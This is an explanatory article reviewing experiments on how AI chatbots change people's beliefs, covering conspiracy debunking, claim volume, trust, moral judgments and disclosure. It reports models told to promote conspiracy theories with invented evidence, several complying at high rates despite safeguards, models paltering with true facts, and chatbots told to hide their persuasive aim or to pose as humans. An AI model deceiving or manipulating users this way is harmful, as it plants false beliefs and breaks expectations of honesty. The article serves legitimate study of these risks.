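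Conversations about conspiracy theories are at least as dense with claims. In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues counted about 35 claims per conversation, of which roughly a dozen were concrete and relevant to the theory itself.

The political experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that these conversations work because they are tailored. Some of the models received the person's written explanation of their view before the conversation, much as GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. This and other kinds of personalisation added less than half a point on average. But the models without this information could still respond to whatever people wrote during the conversation, and talking with an AI persuaded people 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message from one. Conspiracy theories also often rest on a particular factual mistake, such as the one about the flag, that the right fact can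 correct. Opinions about tax or immigration rarely do, so tailoring might well matter more for conspiracy theories.

### Persuasion went up and accuracy went down

If people respond to the number of claims, it matters a great deal whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of claims made in the political conversations in their study. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not.

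The most persuasive setups were generally less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

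This doesn't mean that the false claims were what persuaded people. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones made the AI more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Most likely, an AI pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to guess. But the false claims don't seem to have made the AI less persuasive either, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that people were weighing what they read.

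The 2024 debunking dialogues were much more accurate, at least in the small sample that a professional checked. This is probably because an AI arguing against a false theory has plenty of true facts to use before it needs to guess.

### Slowing the AI down

Limiting how much the AI can write tests the effect of volume more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them beforehand, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

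The researchers then used the AI to coach 43 of the debaters it had beaten, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. Next they had the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. It then made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI made a third as many claims but still moved people nearly 10 points, about 70 percent of the original effect. The number of claims therefore explains the AI's advantage over people much better than it explains why either of them persuades anyone. Consistent with this, *Just the facts* found that concise dialogues still worked. They may have worked somewhat less well, but groups of about 160 would probably be too small to reveal a loss of 4 points.

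The restriction changed more than the number of claims. People also had to wait, and their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt each fell by 6 to 7 points. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far, which suggests that the lost information mattered most.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, but they can't tell from their data which ones are correct. Each fact may persuade people a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, whatever is on it.

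Perhaps the chatbot's first six facts meant nothing to the woman and the seventh, about the rod in the flag, changed her mind. Giving her many facts would then have been a clumsy way of finding the one that answered her reason for the belief, and she would have changed her mind because of that answer. If she was only impressed by the number of facts, a dozen invented ones would have persuaded her just as well.

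Some of the results suggest, uncomfortably, that people were persuaded by the number of claims whether or not the claims were accurate. Across the 13 groups compared, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 percent. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

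### Trust and friendliness

The dialogues reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more. In 2024, Costello and colleagues tested many personal characteristics together, including politics, education, religiosity and how much people used AI. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted a larger effect. This result is less secure than the main one, because the analysis predates the correction of the data and the corrected summary doesn't mention trust. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated fall in belief ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

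The pooled data from the four 2026 experiments show the same pattern in nearly 4,000 other people. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both debunking and promoting dialogues, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI moved 4.2 points less. They may have moved less because they had seen AI make mistakes, though the data don't show this.

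Trust helped the AI persuade people whether it was informing or misleading them. If people can't see a chatbot's instructions, their trust in it is a poor guide to the truth, because it would lead them to a false belief just as readily if the chatbot had been told to mislead them.

Trust can matter this much even though an AI without counterevidence achieves so little, because there are two ways to rely on an authority. The woman might accept that the landing was real because the AI says so, but the failure of dialogues without counterevidence suggests that this doesn't happen much. Or she might accept that there was a rod because the AI says so, and then work out for herself what follows about the flag. In that case she needs both evidence to reason from and trust in the chatbot, since she has only its word that the rod existed.

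The evidence on trust is correlational, since nobody assigned people to trust AI, and more trusting people may just be more agreeable. The effect also doesn't have to depend on trust in machines, because *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the dialogues also work when people think they are talking to a human. *Just the facts* suggests that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, which fits with the debaters catching up with the slower AI. It also gives a rival explanation for the size of the effect, which is that people defer to a source that seems impartial and well informed.

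Friendliness looks like the weakest explanation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested the effects of warmth and of tailoring replies to the person's context, and found that a neutral assistant that did no tailoring persuaded people at least as well as any of the tailored ones. People still deferred to the AI over experts. But a friendly tone might make people less careful about what they accept. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong.

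### Does "the facts did it" mean that people reasoned well?

The 2024 researchers thought that people had probably reasoned their way to a new view, partly because the effect lasted. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as who is speaking. Changes that come by the central route tend to last longer, and participants' belief in their conspiracy theories was still down after two months.

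This inference is sensible but uncertain, because someone who accepted the AI's conclusion and never thought about the flag again might give the same rating two months later. Conversations full of facts also don't always have lasting effects. In the British political experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Perhaps the effects on conspiracy beliefs last longer because a person who has lost a specific reason for belief doesn't easily get it back, while news and friends keep influencing political opinions, but nobody has tested that explanation.

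The inference from "the facts did it" to "people reasoned well" also has a more basic problem. To change her mind well, the woman has to judge whether a rod would explain the flag and whether there really was a rod. She can judge the first on her own, but she has to take the chatbot's word for the second, at least until she can look it up. If the chatbot had invented the rod, she would have reasoned just as well and been just as convinced. Costello and colleagues write in their 2026 article that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation."

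People are somewhat sensitive to the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 82 percent of first trials when they argued for the right answer and 60 percent when they argued for a wrong one. That is a real difference, but people still put up little resistance to wrong answers, since most were persuaded.

Understanding and deference can occur together. The woman may fully understand the argument about the flag while relying entirely on the chatbot's word about the rod. Trusting it on that point isn't irrational if she has some reason to think the chatbot is reliable.

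Several experiments could show how much people respond to an answer to their reason for believing, and how much to the look of evidence. In one, researchers would keep the number of claims the same but vary whether the claims address that reason. If people doubted the moon landing because of how the flag moved, one group would hear about the rod that held it out, and another would hear equally true facts about the moon that have no bearing on the flag. If belief fell equally in both groups, people would be responding to the look of evidence. The existing experiments don't settle this, because they either removed the counterevidence altogether or changed its amount along with other things.

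Another test is to ask people afterwards to explain in their own words why their original reason no longer convinces them, and then to answer a believer's reply that the AI never covered. Someone who understood that a rod held out the flag in the moon-landing footage can say what would happen to a flag without one, while someone who deferred to the AI can say only that it seemed sure. The main results so far come from slider ratings, which measure how much people's beliefs changed but not whether they could defend their new position.

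Researchers could also let people confirm most of the AI's claims from an independent source, and then reveal that one claim was false. People who had followed the argument should give up only the beliefs that depended on that claim. People who had been persuaded by the number of claims would lose a little confidence regardless of which one was false, and people who had relied on the AI's general authority might lose a lot.

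The most demanding test is to have people judge a new claim without the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) notes that it is unclear how much of the effect of such dialogues comes from reliance on the chatbot and how much from skills people have learned. People who only relied on the chatbot's judgment will have to consult it again when they encounter another theory.

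## Can the same kind of dialogue make people believe falsehoods?

If people take most of a chatbot's facts on trust, a similar conversation ought to be able to lead them to a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (previously titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). The chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory with about half of the participants and for one with the rest.

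One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim 49. The AI described supposedly classified documents and said laboratory tests had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. It then described damage to health and the environment, and its replies matched the participant's growing outrage. The participant ended by writing that people needed to stand up to those in power, and rated the claim 99.

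### Why the researchers chose people who were unsure

The believers from the 2024 experiments would have been a poor group for testing whether the AI could increase belief, because someone who already rates a theory at 90 out of 100 can't go much higher. Having the AI promote theories to sceptics and debunk them for believers would have made the two effects hard to compare. Believers and sceptics differ psychologically in many ways, so a gap between the effects might have come from those differences rather than from the side the AI took.

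They therefore asked each participant to name a theory they were unsure about and explain why they partly believed and partly doubted it. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation, where the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The person's own description was the opening message, as in the 2024 study. People could stop after two messages or send up to ten, and on average they sent four or five.

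Because of this design, the experiments can't show whether an AI could persuade someone who is sure the moon landings happened that they were faked, or make a committed believer more committed. People also tend to be unsure about theories that are somewhat plausible. The common topics included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has shown to be false, so an AI arguing for it isn't clearly promoting a falsehood. But the promoting dialogues also increased belief in plainly false claims. Among the 43 people in Study 1 who were unsure whether 9/11 was an inside job, belief rose about 19 points after a promoting dialogue and fell about 26 after a debunking one.

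### The same model moved people both ways

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence, whether it was promoting a conspiracy theory or debunking one. Belief rose 13.6 points after the promoting dialogues and fell 12.1 points after the debunking dialogues. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant.

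For Study 2 the researchers switched to the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose 11.9 points when the model was instructed to promote a theory and fell 12.9 points when it was instructed to argue against one, so the safeguards made no detectable difference. The promoting dialogues raised belief even though all participants had read a consent form warning that information in the study might not be accurate.

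These experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Because participants were randomly assigned to the promoting or debunking AI, the gap of about 25 points between the two groups must come from what the AI argued. How much each AI contributed to that gap is less certain, because ratings may drift on their own. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points without any persuasion, the promoting AI in Study 1 raised them by almost 16 points and the debunking AI lowered them by only about 10. The experiments show clearly that one model can persuade people in either direction, but they are weaker evidence that it does both equally well.

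The effects also spread to conspiracy theories that people had not discussed, with general belief in conspiracies rising after dialogues that promoted a conspiracy theory and falling after dialogues that debunked one. A similar spread in the 2024 experiments could have come from either better judgment or a general change in how plausible conspiracies seem. The rise after promotion fits the second explanation more easily, although a misleading conversation might also make people's judgment worse.

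### Telling the AI to be truthful

In Study 3, the researchers added a truth constraint by instructing the AI to persuade only with accurate claims. Dialogues promoting a conspiracy theory then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking dialogues still lowered it by about 11.

| Experiment | Model | Promoting dialogue | Debunking dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
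| Study 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3 | Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | +4.55 | about −11 |

The constraint weakened promotion partly because the AI made no attempt to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the dialogues where it was supposed to promote it. When the researchers read 60 such conversations, they saw that the AI had often started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

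In the other 85 percent, the AI argued for the theory, but with only 64 percent of the effect it had in Study 2. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction in the effect largely to the conversations in which the AI changed sides. On their published figures, though, the weaker persuasion in the other conversations seems to matter about as much. In 15 percent of conversations, belief fell by about 14 points instead of rising by about 12, which lowers the average by nearly 4 points. Weaker persuasion in the rest lowers it by nearly 4 more.

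We can't attribute all of this reduction to the instruction to be truthful, because the researchers also withdrew the permission to invent evidence. The comparison with Study 2 is also between separate samples, and the people in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers did not preregister the study separately and describe all its results as exploratory. Still, the reduction is large, and there is no obvious reason why the younger sample would resist promotion but not debunking.

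The result is less reassuring when the comparison includes only conversations in which the AI would have argued for either side. In these, debunking under the truth constraint moved people only 3.1 points further than promotion (interval 0.1 to 6.1). An AI that sticks to accurate claims but is willing to use them to support a bad conclusion seems to lose only part of its power to persuade.

### Misleading people with true statements

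Much of what the promoting AI wrote was accurate even when it was allowed to make things up. A model with web access scored the claims that supported the AI's side from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false. In Study 1, 26.5 percent of these claims were false in promoting dialogues, compared with 11.8 percent in debunking ones. Belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of each study's promoting dialogues, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

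Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. An AI can do it by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting two facts side by side so that they seem connected. The invented example below uses arithmetic to show how far this can shift the beliefs of someone who makes no mistake in reasoning.

Suppose a town library burns down, and a rumour spreads that the council and a property developer secretly arranged the fire. Ten facts bear on the rumour. Three support it: the council had met the developer that month, the sprinklers were off for repairs, and the developer made an offer for the land a week later. The other seven count against it. For instance, investigators traced the fire to a faulty heater, the council had just paid for a new roof, and it rejected the developer's offer.

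The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose each of the three supporting facts would be twice as likely to turn up if the rumour were true as if it were false, so each doubles the odds. Suppose each of the other seven halves them, and that the facts are independent, so learning one doesn't change the weight of another. A woman who has no idea whether the rumour is true starts with odds of 1.

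- If she hears only the three supporting facts, her odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or 89 percent.
- If she hears all ten, she must also halve the odds seven times, which divides them by 128. Her odds become 8/128 = 1/16, a probability of 1/17, or about 6 percent.

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the three statements, and the woman weighed each one correctly. Her only error was to assume that the facts she heard were a fair sample of all the facts, and she couldn't have learned otherwise from the conversation. If she had known that there were ten facts and that the speaker would mention every one that supported the rumour and no others, she could have worked out that the other seven counted against it. But few people know how much an AI has left out.

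The same arithmetic applies to debunking. An AI that told her only the seven facts against the rumour would bring her to odds of 1/128, a probability below 1 percent. She would be right to doubt the rumour, but surer than the evidence warrants. If the AI meant to hide the other three facts, this would also be paltering, whether or not paltering counts as manipulation.

A persuader doesn't even have to leave facts out. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave language models six stipulated facts in each of 160 scenarios, three in favour of a decision and three against it. Each model wrote a summary under a neutral instruction, then another on behalf of an organisation with a goal, such as a financial company that wants people to invest. Across 12 model setups, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording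 changed. By this test, a summary is more slanted if, for example, it calls a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

In those scenarios the models had only six facts to pass on, so there was little to gain by dropping one, and the omission would have been obvious. A conversation about the Kennedy assassination can draw on thousands of facts and must omit nearly all of them. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only how the summaries changed, not whether readers made different decisions.

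*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares how much four misleading tactics used by an AI shopping assistant harm users' choices: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Before the model was trained on human feedback, which teaches it to give replies that people rate highly, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After the training, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most damaging of the four, even though nobody had instructed the model to mislead.

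So requiring each claim to be true still leaves an AI a lot of room to mislead people. To prevent this, an instruction would also have to cover the overall impression, for example by requiring the AI to mention the strongest facts on the other side. The researchers did not test such an instruction.

### Newer models differed sharply

Study 4 used four of the most advanced models available at the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. All had their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

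| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and declined in another 15.6 percent. As a result, belief fell about as much as it had in the deliberate debunking dialogues with GPT-4o. A capable model can therefore behave as though it had a truth constraint even when instructed otherwise. The other three models show that making models more capable doesn't automatically produce this behaviour.

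Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini or Grok but raised belief at least as much. This fits the results on paltering and the earlier finding that inaccurate claims add to persuasion only through their number. It doesn't prove either point, because the models also differed in style and in how much they wrote.

When told to debunk, Claude, Gemini and Grok lowered belief by between 17 and 25 points, so their effects were generally larger than GPT-4o's for both raising and lowering belief. The difference may come from longer conversations rather than greater capability. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o, and the median conversation lasted nearly ten minutes instead of five or six.

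A model's willingness to promote a claim also depends on the topic, so its behaviour on one subject is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Anthropic's safeguards evidently covered extremism much better than conspiracy theories, which Claude Opus 4.6 promoted in 97 percent of conversations.

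Developers have since replaced all four models in Study 4, so the table describes early 2026 and doesn't show which company's chatbot is safest now. Some later tests look at what AI systems do without instructions to mislead. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's summaries, which a person might see after looking up a rumour about "15-minute cities", an approach to urban planning.

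These tests measure something different from Study 4. A chatbot that answers ordinary questions reliably can still promote falsehoods if someone writes a system instruction telling it to.

### Does the truth have any advantage?

The averages in Studies 1 and 2 suggest that debunking has no advantage over promoting a conspiracy theory, but very large changes of mind were more common after debunking. In Study 1, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points in a debunking dialogue, compared with 8 percent in a promoting one. Promotion more often produced small changes, leaving people thinking that there might be some truth in the theory. Study 4 showed the same pattern.

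Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. The average participant in Study 1 started at 55, so ratings had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The researchers would need to compare people with equal room in both directions to find out how much of the difference this explains.

The researchers also corrected what the promoting AI had told people. They first warned participants that the AI might have used false information. Then a new copy of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation in Study 1 and 3.2 points lower in Study 2, so people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least within a few minutes.

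In Study 4, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people who had just had a debunking dialogue, and the fall in belief persisted. This is a real advantage for the truth, since the correction had undone the effect of dialogues that promoted falsehoods.

Outside an experiment, though, people are rarely corrected immediately by someone who knows exactly what they were told. Because the researchers corrected all the participants before they left, nobody knows whether the increases in belief would have lasted two months, as the reductions did in 2024. The researchers also didn't test the reverse order, in which an AI promoting a conspiracy theory tries to undo a debunking dialogue, so whoever speaks last may have some advantage regardless of the truth.

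Evidence from another team suggests that being right makes an AI more persuasive mainly with people who already have a firm view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which people answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI. The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer only if people had been very confident of their first answer. If the same holds for conspiracy theories, the truth would have helped least with the people Costello and colleagues recruited, who had no firm view, and an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory might do worse with confident sceptics.

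In the same experiments, people learned little from being misled when nobody told them about it. When participants received no feedback, an AI that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them in the final round 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an AI that had always been right. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot also usually get no feedback on whether it was right.

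### People liked the misleading AI at least as much

In Studies 1 and 2, people rated the promoting AI more favourably than the debunking one. In Study 1, they gave it 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how much new information it provided, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI. They thought its arguments were stronger and its manner less adversarial, and they judged the two equally unbiased. Their general trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more after talking to the promoting AI.

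This result is understandable because the participants had chosen theories that they half believed, so a promoting AI agreed with part of what they thought and a debunking AI had to contradict it. The case for a conspiracy theory probably also contains more that is new to people than the official account does. Still, the result means that people can't tell whether a chatbot was honest from how good the experience was.

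One sentence in the 2026 article seems to contradict all this. Pooling the conversations in which the AI did as instructed from all four studies, Costello and colleagues write that people's evaluations were higher in the debunking group by 0.23 standard deviations, and trust by 0.09. They state the opposite in their abstract and discussion, and don't explain the discrepancy.

The sentence most likely names the wrong group. The gap in trust was also about 0.09 or 0.10 standard deviations in Studies 1 and 2, but there it favoured the promoting AI. The pooled result could be correct as written only if people in the two later studies preferred the debunking AI by enough to outweigh the first two, something like three quarters of a standard deviation. Until the researchers clear this up, the claim that people prefer a misleading AI is well supported for GPT-4o in Studies 1 and 2 but uncertain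 for newer models.

### What people would post

Beliefs affect other people mainly when someone shares them. In Study 4, participants wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models judged whether each post argued for or against the theory. One of the researchers checked 150 posts and agreed with the models on 87 percent of them.

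After debunking dialogues, the share of people who would probably post something in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After dialogues meant to promote the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 percentage points with Claude and with Grok and by 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, that share fell by about 21 points.

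When the AI did as instructed, debunking changed people's posts about three times as much as promotion did. The article also gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but this is a misleading measure of how people respond to falsehoods. It includes the many promoting dialogues in which GPT-5.2 argued for the other side. Those dialogues brought the average effect of promotion close to zero, and dividing by such a small number produces a very large ratio.

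The two kinds of dialogue moved private beliefs by similar amounts, so changes in belief can't explain the difference. Debunking had a larger effect on posts even among people whose belief had not moved toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing false information can damage their reputation. For example, someone may finish the dialogue thinking the chemtrail theory is probably partly true, but not want to say so to friends and colleagues.

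If reputation is the reason, the advantage may come more from a view's being respectable than from its being true. Someone who suspected in the 1960s that the CIA was secretly experimenting on people would have been right, but would have had the same reason to keep quiet. It is hard to separate the effect of respectability from the effect of truth in an experiment where most of the theories are false.

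The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories. They instead measured what people said they would share. They argue that participants weren't just trying to please them, since people doing that would also have said they were willing to share the theory after a dialogue promoting it. This is a fair point, but people may find it easier to please a researcher by moving a slider than by putting their name to a strange claim.

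### Moral judgments

Chatbots may also be able to push people either way on moral questions, not just factual ones. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Examples included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a player passing the ball only to his close friends. After rating each case, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot based on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Four of the conversations were about the case, and four were about neutral topics.

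In the conversations about the cases, the chatbot's instructions were to shift the person's rating without revealing the direction. It asked questions that brought out excuses, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the person had rated the case above 5, and questions that brought out the harm done if the rating was below 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 in the first group and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 in the second. When 47 of the participants answered again about two weeks later, the ratings had stayed near these new levels. Ratings of the cases that people had not discussed barely changed on average.

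The immediate shift is fairly convincing, because high and low ratings of the undiscussed cases did not drift toward the middle during the five minutes. Over two weeks, however, those high ratings did drift down without any persuasion. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent lasting effect could be regression to the mean. The sample was also small and young, with an average age of about 23.

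Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. That isn't strong evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Changing someone's rating of a selfish football player by a point is also a smaller effect than changing their moral values, and the effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved was inconsistent.

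Even with these limits, the experiment raises a difficulty that the conspiracy studies mostly avoid. The moral chatbot needed almost no facts, because it worked by choosing which considerations to raise, and a fact-checker could not have marked its questions true or false. People can in principle check a claim about barium in the air, and a truth constraint would forbid the AI from inventing the laboratory tests.

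## Does the effect survive when people know what the AI is trying to do?

The mechanic who shows a customer her worn brake pad could tell her that he wants her to replace her brakes, and the pad would look just as worn. But if he talked about her children to make her too anxious to ask questions, he could hardly tell her why he was doing it. This suggests a publicity test for persuasion, under which influence is suspect if it works only while its aim is hidden. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed.

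A person talking to a chatbot may not know that it is an AI, that it is meant to change their mind, or what instructions it has. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues told participants they would be talking to an AI, to avoid deceiving them, but didn't show them its instructions. The published methods also don't mention telling participants beforehand that the AI would argue against their theory, though most could probably work that out after reading several hundred words against it. The researchers did publish the instructions and suggested that disclosing them might make believers more willing to use a debunking chatbot.

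### Does it matter whether people think the speaker is human?

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they would be talking to an AI and the rest that they would be talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the messages in both cases. About half of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the others discussed a different kind of claim that most experts reject. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, and the label made no significant difference to either.

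The word "expert" could describe an AI as well as a human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. But "expert" also suggests authority, so the label changed both how human and how authoritative the AI seemed. If people are more guarded with a human but more trusting of an expert, the two effects could have cancelled out.

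Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in their paper *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They studied 554 people in the United States and Britain, recruited for their negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Some discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Others talked to the same model but believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies and ran the study only during office hours. In both groups the model rewrote its replies to sound human, so that the messages would differ only in their label.

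Belief fell by 12.9 points when people thought they were talking to a human and by 7.1 points when they knew they were talking to an AI. It rose by 0.8 points in a control group that discussed the fire department. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine. But people saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

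This gap may be overstated, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. That was nearly a third of the group, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had changed their beliefs as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4. If they hadn't changed their beliefs at all, the gap would be less than 2.

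Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differed from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of chatbots. But in both experiments, belief fell among people who knew they were talking to an AI, so the effect doesn't depend on hiding this. Hiding it might still make a chatbot more persuasive about health, which gives dishonest campaigns a reason to do so.

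### Telling people about the aim and the instructions

On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether telling people this changes how much they are persuaded, and whether telling them more helps.

They had 1,500 British adults talk for two to six rounds with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, which argued in each conversation for one of 60 government policies. They chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments. They also used the most persuasive instruction from those experiments, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade.

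One group saw no notice, and a second saw a card and a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the same card with an added warning that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the name of the policy it would argue for, and its quoted instructions. The card also said that the chatbot had instructions not to mention its goal. Everyone who got a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

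Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

People learned something new from the full disclosure. They argued back more, rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, and rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain why the effect shrank. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it.

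### Why did disclosure matter in one experiment and not the other?

The debunking dialogues in *Just the facts* reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people were told the AI's aim. Rand told Nieman Lab that they "still worked just as well".

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments. The debunking experiment had small groups, but it would probably still have detected a halving of the effect if people's answers varied about as much as in the 2024 study. It could easily have missed a loss of a few points, so disclosure may have weakened the debunking dialogues a little.

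| | *Just the facts* | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | A conspiracy theory the person believed | A policy the researchers assigned at random |
| **What people learned** | The AI's aim | Its aim, position and instructions, including the order to hide the aim |
| **The AI's position** | Usually true | A matter of political judgment |
| **Result of disclosure** | No clear loss | About half the effect lost |

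The wording probably explains a good part of the difference. People who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their minds know that it argues for one side, but if they also learn that it was instructed to hide this, they have a reason to doubt its honesty. In the policy experiment, the researchers presented the conversation to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Even people who saw no card therefore had some reason to expect persuasion, which makes it more likely that the details weakened the effect, rather than simply knowing that the chatbot was meant to persuade. But the third group received all the details together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

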